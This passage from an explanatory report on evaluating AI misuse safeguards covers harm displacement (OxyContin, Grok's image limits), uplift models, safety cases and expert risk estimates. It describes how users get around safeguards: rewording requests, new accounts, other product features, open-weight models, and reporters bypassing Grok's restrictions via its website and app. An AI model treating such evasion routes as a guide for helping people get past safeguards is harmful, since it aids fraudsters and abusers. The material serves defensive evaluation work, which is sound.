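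Medical regulators also accept surrogates before the evidence is complete. Weir and Taylor recommend using conditional approval more often, in which a regulator allows a treatment based on a surrogate and reassesses it after a trial that measures outcomes that matter to patients. NICE asks companies that rely on a surrogate to provide evidence linking it to the final outcome and to quantify the uncertainty. An AI company could do much the same by publishing its assumed mechanism and weights, stating what result would make it abandon them, and setting a date to check.

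## Check whether the harm has moved to another route

If a fraudster blocked by the scam filter gets a message somewhere else and sends it, the filter has moved the harm instead of preventing it. This is called displacement, and it is one way that a safeguard's own measure can improve while victims lose as much as before, or more.

### Routes around a safeguard

The fraudster's easiest route is to reword the request in the same chat. He can also open a new account or try another feature of the same product, such as an image tool that puts text in a picture. Outside the company's control, he can use another company's assistant, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on his own computer. He can also copy an old scam without using AI.

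In the running example, the proximal measure is the share of conversations in which usable scam text reaches the user. It covers only some of these routes:

| Route | Does the measure detect it? | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | Yes, if the filter is actually blocking and the judge recognises the reworded text | Results per person as well as per conversation |
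| New account | It counts the text but doesn't connect it to the blocked user | Accounts linked by phone number or payment card |
| Another feature | Only if the sample includes that feature | The same measure on every feature |
| Another company's assistant | No | That company's data, or a study of what blocked people do next |
| Open-weight model | No | Tests of such models, and the same kind of study |
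| No AI | No | The same kind of study, or fraud reports that include the message |

A fraudster who needs five tries to get a scam message still gets it, so the evaluator should also count the people who eventually succeed.

### When displacement cancels the benefit

In the earlier example, fraudsters obtain 100 usable texts, and the filter stops 50 crude ones that each cause a loss with probability 0.001. Expected losses fall from 0.59 to 0.54, a saving of 0.05. Now suppose that 20 of the blocked users each get one text elsewhere. If each of those texts causes a loss with probability 0.0025, they add

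20 × 0.0025 = 0.05

and the saving is gone. If the probability is 0.01, they add 0.20, and total expected losses rise to 0.74, which is 25% more than without the filter.

| Blocked users who get a text elsewhere | Losses if each text has probability 0.001 | If 0.0025 | If 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.565 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.665 | 1.04 |

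If d is the number of replacement texts per blocked text, and k is how dangerous a replacement is compared with the text it replaces, then

net saving = direct saving × (1 − d × k)

With 20 replacements for 50 blocked texts, d is 0.4, so the filter does more harm than good if a replacement is more than 2.5 times as dangerous as a blocked text. That is plausible if the other tool tailors its messages, since a tailored text in this example is 50 times as dangerous as a crude one.

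Only additional texts count as displacement. If a fraudster already used three assistants and would have sent the same messages from the other two without the safeguard, his use of those two is part of the baseline.

### OxyContin and heroin

In 2010 a drug company made a widely abused painkiller harder to misuse, and two groups of economists later concluded that the change had led many users to switch to heroin.

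Purdue Pharma had introduced OxyContin in 1996. Each pill held a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and released it over 12 hours, but crushing the pill could release the whole dose at once. The new version turned gummy when crushed, which made it much harder to snort or inject. Purdue stopped shipping the old pills on 5 August 2010 and began shipping the new ones four days later, according to *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018).

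The change worked when measured close to the safeguard. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that self-reported misuse of OxyContin in a national survey fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But over the same years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little for a decade.

Purdue replaced the pills everywhere at once, so there was no group without the new version to compare. Alpert and colleagues used the fact that states differed in how much misuse there was to displace. Before the change, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Their basic model is a form of difference-in-differences:

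heroin deaths in state s, year t = state effect + year effect + δₜ × (earlier misuse in state s) + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for national changes, such as a general fall in the price of heroin. The coefficient δₜ is then the difference in heroin deaths in year t, relative to 2009, associated with one more percentage point of earlier misuse.

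Before 2010, δₜ was close to zero, and states with a lot of OxyContin misuse had no more heroin deaths than the others. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people and a 0.8-point fall in misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse. Since one percentage point is 1,000 people in every 100,000, that is roughly three extra deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin.

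Alpert and colleagues also estimated the national effect. Heroin deaths per person rose by 101% from 2010 to 2013. They calculate that the rise would have been 21% without the reformulated pill, which could therefore explain as much as 80% of the increase. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between states because it depends on predicting what would have happened in a state with no earlier misuse, and no such state exists.

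They found no detectable fall in total overdose deaths. Those estimates are imprecise, so they can't exclude a modest benefit or a modest harm.

For each month from 2009 to 2011, Evans and colleagues tested how strong the evidence was for a change in trend. The most likely month was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked had a significant downward break in trend in the third quarter of 2010, which is evidence against a general change in how doctors prescribed.

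They also divided the states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths before the change were above or below the median. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states where both had been high, and combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew no more slowly there than before. In states where people used a lot of oxycodone but heroin was scarce, growth in combined deaths slowed, and the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. The safeguard apparently saved lives only where heroin was scarce.

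Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. Their national test doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because finding no significant break in combined deaths means only that they couldn't rule out one-for-one replacement.

Other researchers had objected that heroin use was rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge a slight increase in heroin deaths from 2007, but reply that it doesn't explain the sudden change in 2010. A more serious rival explanation is Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to visitors from many other states. But most of the crackdown came in the second half of 2011, and heroin deaths also rose by a factor of 3.5 in states that had little to do with the clinics, compared with 4.5 in states whose residents had used them. From this, Evans and colleagues calculate that the crackdown explains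 at most a quarter of the rise in the states whose residents had used the clinics. Alpert and colleagues got similar estimates when they left out Florida, either alone or with Kentucky and West Virginia.

Because heroin is deadlier, the benefit could disappear even if only some users switched. Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at about 0.15% for recreational users of pain medicines and 0.5% for heroin users. On those figures k is about 3.3, so the benefit is gone once 30% of the people who give up the pills move to heroin. In a small survey of people in drug treatment, which both papers cite, a third of OxyContin users had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin. Only 3% had stopped taking drugs altogether. People in treatment are unlikely to be typical, but among those who gave up the pills, the share who switched to heroin was far above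 30%.

Both studies cover only the first few years, and a pill that is hard to abuse may also prevent people from becoming addicted. Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that this long-run benefit would be small, perhaps 120 deaths prevented a year.

An evaluator who had measured only misuse of OxyContin would have reported a 40% improvement and missed any shift to other drugs. Fraudsters don't depend on scam text the way people with an addiction depend on opioids, and some will give up when a filter blocks them. The comparison is closest for people who are determined to get a particular kind of help and can easily find it elsewhere.

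### The restrictions on Grok

In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's editing of photographs in stages, and at each stage some routes stayed open.

Two outside estimates describe the period before the restrictions. Genevieve Oh's figure was about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had created about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. That is about 11,400 an hour. An evaluator would need to use the same method before and after the restrictions, because a difference between methods could be mistaken for a change in Grok.

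On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, as Nolan (2026) reported. The standalone Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot found that even on X, the limit stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app.

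On 14 January, X announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the block covered subscribers too, but that X described it as a limit on "the Grok account". Matthews (2026) pointed out that the statement did not mention the separate Grok website. Journalists at The Verge could still make such edits the next day.

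WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* describes tests of Grok's website and app. WIRED's reporters used free accounts on the website in the UK and the US to remove the clothes from pictures of two men. The app in the UK asked for a year of birth and then produced the image. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, said his team could still generate nudity on the website "in ways that Grok on X cannot". Some other users reported that they could no longer make the images they had made before.

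These tests are good evidence that a route was open, but they don't measure how much people used it. Measuring that would require counting images on X, the website and the app, before and after the change, using the same definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sexualised images in public replies fell from 1,000 an hour to 100, while those on the website rose from 200 to 700. A count of public replies alone would show a 90% reduction, although the total would have fallen by only a third, from 1,200 to 800.

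Even the total doesn't reflect that images from the two routes may differ in harm. An image in a public reply is visible to strangers at once, and often to the person in it. Someone who makes an image on the website may keep it private, which could make k less than 1. But Bouchaud's comment suggests that the website's images could be more explicit, and their maker can still publish them. An evaluator would have to weight the two kinds of image separately, as with crude and tailored scam texts.

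### A measure from crime research

Criminologists face the same problem when a burglary project in one neighbourhood may send burglars to the next. In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed the weighted displacement quotient, which compares three areas: the target area A, a nearby area B where the crime might go, and a control area C that the project shouldn't affect. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after,

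WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes changes that affected every area. The bottom half is the project's direct effect, which is negative if crime in A fell. If crime in B rose, the top half is positive and the quotient is negative. A value of −1 means displacement cancelled the whole benefit, and a value between −1 and 0 means it cancelled part. A positive value means crime fell nearby as well, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

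For the scam filter, A could be the filtered chat, B another feature of the same product, and C a separate service that blocked users can't join. Suppose that monthly cases of usable scam text fall from 2,000 to 1,000 in A and rise from 500 to 800 in B, while those in C grow from 4,000 to 4,400. Then

WDQ = (800/4,400 − 500/4,000) / (1,000/4,400 − 2,000/4,000) = 0.057 / (−0.273) ≈ −0.21

About a fifth of the cases that the filter removed from feature A moved to feature B. The trend in C implies that without the filter there would have been 2,200 cases in A and 550 in B, so the filter removed 1,200 cases from A and 250 of them moved to B. Using only the raw counts, which fell by 1,000 in A and rose by 300 in B, would put the share at 30%.

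The quotient treats every case as equally harmful. If texts from the other feature were five times as dangerous as those the filter stopped, a WDQ of −0.21 would mean a small net increase in harm. The quotient also covers only the places the evaluator chose as B.

Crime research gives some reason for optimism, because displacement is often only partial. In a 2009 review, Guerette and Bowers found displacement in about a quarter of the comparisons they examined, and found benefits spreading beyond the target area about as often. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction in the target area. But AI companies shouldn't assume the same proportion, because a fraudster can open another chatbot in a new browser tab, whereas a burglar who changes neighbourhoods has to learn new streets and risk being noticed.

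### Choose the routes beforehand and measure each one

Before switching on a safeguard, the evaluator should write down the routes that blocked users are most likely to take and how to measure each one. Choosing routes afterwards makes it too easy to pick one where nothing changed, or to blame the safeguard for a rise that had already begun. By then it may also be too late to collect a baseline. Quick, free routes are likely to matter most, since people will usually try them before they buy a subscription or install software.

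The company can measure routes inside its own products directly by assigning accounts to the filter at random and following both groups across every feature. Suppose each group contains 1,000 fraudsters. In the unfiltered group, all 1,000 get a scam text from the chat and 30 also get one from the image tool. In the filtered group, 500 get one from the chat and 150 get one from the image tool. The filter has reduced scam texts from the chat by 50%, but the total across the company's products has fallen by only 37%, from 1,030 to 650. The 30 image-tool texts in the unfiltered group are the baseline, so the filter caused the other 120 in the filtered group.

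Routes outside the company are harder to measure. Evaluators can send the test requests to rival assistants and open-weight models and grade the answers with the same judge. The grades show whether a substitute exists and how good it is, which helps to estimate k, but not how many people use it. To estimate that, researchers could give volunteers a harmless stand-in for the task, block half of them at random, and let everyone finish with any tool they like. The share of blocked volunteers who finish elsewhere is a rough estimate of d. Real fraudsters may be more persistent than volunteers and know more places to look.

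Open-weight models need particular attention because once someone has downloaded a copy, no company can add a filter to it or close that person's account. How much this matters depends on how far such models lag behind the protected one at the task in question. If an open-weight model catches up after six months, and blocked users can run it easily, the safeguard's benefit is mostly the harm it prevents in those six months. An average lag across many tasks could be badly misleading. A difficult cyberattack may need the newest models for some time, but a fake bank warning takes only a few fluent sentences, which older models write well. For scam text, the remaining obstacle is probably the trouble of installing a model.

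Evaluators should report the net effect, list each route separately, and name the routes they didn't measure. If they can't estimate how many people would switch, a table like the one for the 20 blocked users can show how the net effect depends on that number. An evaluator who believes that at most 10 would switch, and that their new texts would be at most 2.5 times as dangerous as the old ones, can claim that expected losses fall from 0.59 to between 0.54 and 0.565. The benefit is modest, but displacement within those limits doesn't reverse it.

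### A better score may not mean more protection

Companies often improve a safeguard and then make a stronger claim about it, but the improvement may not support that claim if the harm moves to another route. Suppose a new version of the filter stops 80 crude texts instead of 50. If none of the users blocked by the first version found a substitute, that version saved 0.05 victims. But if the 30 additional users blocked by the second version all get equally dangerous texts elsewhere, the second version also saves 0.05. The filter's score rises from 50% to 80%, but the filter prevents no more harm than before.

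The evidence for each claim has to cover the routes the claim includes. A test of the chat can support the claim that the chat gives out less scam text. To claim that the company's products give out less, the evaluator must also measure the other features. To claim that fraudsters have less scam text to send, the evaluator needs evidence about tools the company doesn't control.

How easily people can avoid a filter by going elsewhere depends partly on what other companies do, so a filter can be worthwhile even if its users currently switch to another assistant. Suppose that fraudsters can choose between two equally good assistants and have no other source of scam text. If one company adds a perfect filter, everyone moves to the other assistant and the net effect is zero. When the second company adds the same filter, all the scam text disappears. Judging each filter separately would credit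 the second with the whole reduction, although both were needed. An estimate of net effect should therefore state which other safeguards were in place at the time, and the evaluator should repeat it when they change.

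## Turn the measured effect into an estimate of harm

A company that knows its safeguard blocks 95% of harmful requests, and has allowed for the people who go elsewhere, still doesn't know whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Blocking 95% might be enough if the requests are for crude scam messages, but even 99% might be too low if they are for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The answer also depends on how many people ask, how soon they give up, and what they could do without the assistant.

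The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents turning a measured effect into an estimate of harm as a key challenge, because a company needs to know what score is good enough for a given level of risk. One proposed solution is the uplift model that Clymer and colleagues built for their hypothetical developer. It converts the extra time an offender needs because of safeguards into an estimate of added harm.

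### From testers' hours to expected harm

Experts write a set of requests that represents the help an offender would need to cause harm by the route the developer is considering. Testers then try to get the requests answered, and each tester's results give a curve of hours spent against requests fulfilled.

Clymer and colleagues want any error in these curves to make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Testers may therefore reword or split up requests and start with the easiest ones, whereas a real offender needs particular answers. The developer pays testers a bonus for success and avoids those who own shares in the company, since they would have a reason to fail.

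To account for bans, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, but tells them when the system would have banned them and adds time to their totals for each ban. A second team estimates how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. Experts then adjust that estimate for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a tester spends 40 hours on the requests and would have lost four accounts, each taking five hours to replace, the total is 60 hours.

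To get from hours to harm, the developer needs two more curves. One gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after t hours of work, p(t). The other, f(t), describes how long people are willing to spend. If a is the number of attempts a year and D the average damage from a success, then

risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance that a typical attempt succeeds. The developer calculates the risk without the assistant, with the assistant unprotected, and with the safeguards on. Only p(t) changes between these situations. To get the protected curve, the developer delays the unprotected one by the time that evasion takes. If an offender makes Q requests an hour, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) hours, then

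p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk without any assistant.

### A worked example

In a simplified, invented case, 1,000 people start a harmful project each year. The share willing to spend at least t hours on it is exp(−t/50), which means that people give up after 50 hours on average. The project takes 200 hours without AI, 120 with an unprotected assistant, and 180 with safeguards that add 60 hours. The example assumes that anyone who puts in the required hours succeeds and anyone who stops earlier fails. The expected number of successes is then 1,000 × exp(−hours/50):

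| Situation | Hours needed | People who succeed | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 18.3 | 0 |
| Unprotected assistant | 120 | 90.7 | 72.4 |
| Safeguards that add 60 hours | 180 | 27.3 | 9.0 |
| Safeguards that add 30 hours | 150 | 49.8 | 31.5 |

Safeguards that add a 60-hour delay cut the number of added successes from about 72 a year to 9. Safeguards that add only 30 hours would leave more than three times as many. If the company had decided to accept at most 20 added successes a year, only the stronger safeguards would pass.

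Without safeguards, the assistant saves people 80 hours. If the safeguards add more than 80 hours to the work, people are quicker without the assistant, so it doesn't increase the number who complete the harmful task.

The same calculation shows why the block rate is a poor guide by itself. Suppose the project needs 60 answers and the safeguards block 95% of attempts at random, so that each answer takes 20 tries on average. If a try takes one minute, the safeguards add 20 hours and the assistant adds about 42 people. If a try takes three minutes, they add 60 hours and the assistant adds nine. (A universal jailbreak would upset this arithmetic, because an offender who found one would get the remaining answers at the first try.)

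### Measured inputs and expert judgement

Only part of the model comes from measurement:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Which requests represent the route to harm | Expert judgement |
| Hours needed to get past the filters and refusals | Measured with testers |
| Hours lost to bans | Measured, with an expert adjustment for illegal methods |
| Hours the project takes with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model's abilities |
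| Hours the project takes without AI | Expert judgement |
| How long people will persist | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. For the worked example it gives:

| Change to the example | Added, unprotected | Added, with safeguards | Share prevented |
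|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 9.0 | 88% |
| Safeguards add 30 hours instead of 60 | 72.4 | 31.5 | 57% |
| People persist for 25 hours on average | 7.9 | 0.4 | 95% |
| People persist for 100 hours on average | 165.9 | 30.0 | 82% |
| The project takes 250 hours without AI | 84.0 | 20.6 | 75% |

The most troublesome input is how long real offenders would persist, which testers can't measure. Raising the average from 25 to 100 hours increases the number of added successes with safeguards from 0.4 to 30, but the share of added successes that the safeguards prevent stays between 82% and 95%. The model is therefore much more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that the remaining risk is below a limit.

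The estimate of the unaided time also matters. If the project would take 250 hours without AI instead of 200, the added number more than doubles and exceeds the limit of 20, although the safeguards work exactly as before.

Errors can also come from the model's structure. Clymer and colleagues list six simplifying assumptions and acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. The model assumes, for example, that the number of attempts is fixed. If the protected assistant made the project look feasible and 1,500 people started it instead of 1,000, then 41 of them would succeed, and the assistant would add about 23 successes instead of nine.

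### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues outline one that starts from the claim that the protected assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a set threshold. They divide this into smaller claims that someone can check, including that the test requests are representative, that the testers are at least as capable as the offenders, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

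The argument also has to remain true after launch, when far more people look for weaknesses. The developer therefore keeps testing and promises that if it sees the estimated risk approaching the threshold, it will correct the problem within a month, by restricting access if necessary.

To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because offenders still needed a long time to finish their projects. The delay depends on those inputs, and a harm that takes only days to carry out would leave no time to react.

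This makes the approach a poor fit for the scam filter. A fraudster needs only one message and can use it the same afternoon, so neither the hours of persistence nor the one-month grace period matters much. A more suitable estimate weights the scam texts that get through by the losses they are likely to cause.

### Compared with what?

The uplift model subtracts the people who would have succeeded anyway. The result is the marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Most established safety-critical industries instead assess residual risk, the total that remains after precautions. In the worked example, the residual risk is 27 successes a year and the marginal risk is nine.

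There are precedents for comparing a new system with what already exists. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Under a framework that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for openly released AI models, evaluators consider existing defences and how easily people could defend against any new risk, according to the summary in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024).

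However, AI companies use different baselines. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some compare a new model with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model, and others with competitors' models. The choice can decide the result. Suppose an open-weight model already lets people finish the project in 150 hours, so that 49.8 people succeed whatever the company does. The company's unprotected assistant would then add 41 successes instead of 72. Its protected assistant would add none because the open-weight model is quicker, so the company's marginal risk would fall from nine to zero without any improvement in its safeguards.

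*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily. But it also finds that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. A company that claims low marginal risk without such a comparison hasn't shown that the risk is low.

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the baseline keeps moving. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially. In the worked example, suppose eight successive releases each cut 10 hours from the project, bringing it from 200 hours down to 120. Each release adds between 4 and 16 people compared with the one before, so all eight stay under a limit of 20, even though together they add 72. A company can guard against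 this by also comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as the 200 hours the project takes without AI.

### Cyberattack estimates from experts

Most of the inputs to such models come from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI that applied this method to one step of a cyberattack. The researchers told security experts the hardest problem an AI model could solve in a standard hacking test, and asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to create working malware. From a starting point of 25% without AI, the experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that had mastered the test.

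The researchers left out two experts' answers because they had misunderstood the question. The others still disagreed widely.

A larger study followed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, using the formula

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

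The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every step, so small errors in the estimate for each step compound. If each step of a five-step attack is estimated to have an 80% chance of success, the estimated chance for the whole attack is 33%. If the true figure for each step is 90%, the true chance is 59%.

Nine experts estimated each uncertain factor in the harm from ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasoning and estimated again, a procedure based on the Delphi method. A simulation repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

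Too few human experts were available to do this nine times, so a language model playing five kinds of expert made the estimates for the other attacks. The researchers could compare the two on ransomware, where the model's probabilities were close to the humans' but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

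The results also show how the width of a range can affect the answer. In two of the nine models, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the language model expected AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way, and partly because it gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, they use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

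If a factor's most likely value is 10 and its limits are 1 and 100, its average is 23.5. Narrowing the limits to 5 and 15 lowers the average to 10, which more than halves the expected harm even though the most likely value is unchanged.

These estimates assume that attackers have full use of the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model include the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards as a multiplier. A safeguard test would help estimate that probability.

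### Estimates for a rarer harm

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share nobody would stop, the share who would try, the chance of an epidemic, and the likely number of deaths. He compares today's risk with the risk in a future where an AI system without safeguards passes two tests: it raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points in a controlled trial, and it helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges considers satisfactory.

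The number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, mainly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he considers less likely to try. Unlike the uplift model, his estimates also include an increase in attempts due to AI, and he doubles the attempt rate for those groups.

Other researchers have asked experts and forecasters for similar estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how their forecasts would change if a future laboratory trial found that AI helped novices much more than it had in 2025. The table gives median estimates, with 90% ranges where the source provides them.

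| Source | Event | Assumed change in AI | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Deliberate epidemic by a lone attacker, at least 10,000 deaths | Passes both tests | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Eleven reviewers of Righetti | Same | Same | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts | Human-caused epidemic, 100,000 deaths | Several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
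| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 25% of novices succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The estimated increases range from about twofold to sevenfold, but they are based on different assumptions about ability and cover different events. Uplift in a test can also differ from uplift in harm. In the last row, the forecasters assumed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but only about doubled their estimate of the risk.

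Parry and colleagues also asked people to predict the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before it ended, so those forecasts could be checked. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. The virologists' median was 40%, and the median for superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) was 16%. One trial is limited evidence about anyone's judgement, but if experts overestimate how much a model without safeguards helps, an uplift model based on their estimates will also overestimate how much harm the safeguards prevent.

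Righetti estimates that deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000), an increase of 12,000. Suppose, hypothetically, that safeguards kept 80% of would-be attackers from getting the AI system's help. The increase would then be 2,400, or between 1,200 and 3,600 if the true share were anywhere from 70% to 90%. That range is much narrower than the one for the system without safeguards, so testing the safeguards more precisely would do little to narrow the final estimate.

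The central figures are medians, and the averages are much higher because the ranges are so lopsided. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), each average is about four times the median, and the unprotected system would add an average of about 50,000 deaths a year. A company weighing expected harm should use the average, even though it depends heavily on the least certain part of the range.

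### False precision

A critic could object that a figure such as 14,000 deaths a year looks like a measurement but is mostly based on a series of guesses. This is most dangerous when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion, the level of harm that OpenAI's safety framework defines as severe. His reviewers' median estimates imply 6,000 added deaths, or about $50 billion. A company that applied the threshold mechanically would reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of estimates, even though their ranges overlap almost completely.

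The researchers who build these models share some of this concern. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their model's exact numbers, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Choosing cautious input values doesn't solve the problem, because the safety margins multiply. If a developer doubles each of five inputs to be safe, the estimated risk is 32 times as high, and the developer may withhold a useful product for no good reason.

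The main reply is that relying on a bare score requires the same guesses. A company that launches an assistant because its safeguards block 95% of requests is assuming something about who will try and how long they will persist, but nobody outside the company can see those assumptions. With an explicit model, a critic who thinks people would persist for 100 hours can show that the added number rises from 9 to 30. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, and Righetti's reviewers could do this by entering their own values.

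This is a good argument for publishing the model, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. How much accuracy a company needs depends on the decision. If the safeguards in the worked example added 80 hours or more, the assistant would add nobody, no matter how long people persisted. If they added 60 hours, the estimate would range from 0.4 to 30, and the limit is 20, so the company would need better evidence about how long people persist before it could claim that the risk is acceptable.

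## When to measure downstream outcomes as well

A risk model covers only the paths to harm that its builders thought of. Measuring the downstream outcome can reveal harm that arrives by another path, so it is sometimes worth doing even when a proximal measure is easier to interpret.

### What proximal measures can miss

A proximal measure usually tracks one expected mechanism. If a company thinks its crisis response works by getting people to call a helpline, it will count referrals and calls. It won't notice if some users, after seeing the helpline message twice, stop telling the chatbot how they feel and don't tell anyone else either.

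Medicine has a system for catching effects that nobody predicted. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025) describes how doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected vaccine side effects to a US database. These reports helped reveal cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. A measure close to the vaccine's intended effect, such as antibody levels, would not have revealed the problem. The reports have the same biases as AI incident databases, so they are better for flagging a possible problem than for estimating how often it occurs.

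Some harm also builds up too slowly to appear in any one conversation. Suppose a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot for two hours every night and gradually stops seeing friends. A judge could read any of the replies and find nothing wrong. Weidinger and colleagues argue that understanding such risks will require more studies that follow the same people over time. They cite a review which found that fewer than 6% of AI evaluations up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system. Researchers have studied these interactions more since then, including in the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, but those experiments didn't follow people for months.

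A safeguard can also affect people it was never aimed at. The scam filter might block a letter that a recent immigrant needs to send to a bank. The false refusal rate would include the blocked letter, but not the late fee that followed. Other harms have no measure at all. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 measures and found none for violence that technology makes easier, or for cultural, economic or political harm to society.

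Finally, parents and legislators want to know whether fewer people get hurt, and they can't learn that from a company's compliance with its own guidelines. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate output from the longer-term consequences of its use and from broader changes in society. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, measure only the output. Schwartz and colleagues recommend adding field tests of ordinary use and involving the people affected in deciding what to measure.

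Both papers argue for a change in practice, but neither tests whether the change leads to better decisions. Neither calls for a full switch to downstream outcomes. Weidinger and colleagues say that measuring real-world performance doesn't mean waiting for harm to occur. Much of the evidence they want is about what people do with an AI system's answers, which lies between the safeguard and the final harm.

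### When downstream measurement can work

An evaluator has the best chance of measuring a safeguard's effect on harm when the AI system accounts for a large share of that harm and the harm occurs soon after the system is used. The evaluator also needs some users to have the safeguard and others to lack it, for reasons unrelated to their risk, and needs records of harm that don't depend on the safeguard.

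The scam filter does badly on most of these conditions, but a similar safeguard could meet them all. In another invented example, a bank's app has an assistant that can make payments. The safeguard pauses a payment and warns the customer when the conversation shows signs of fraud. The bank randomly assigns 100,000 customers to the app with the safeguard and 100,000 to the app without it. In three months, 300 customers without the safeguard and 200 with it lose money to fraud through payments the assistant made. The difference of 100 customers is about 4.5 standard errors, which is clear evidence of an effect.

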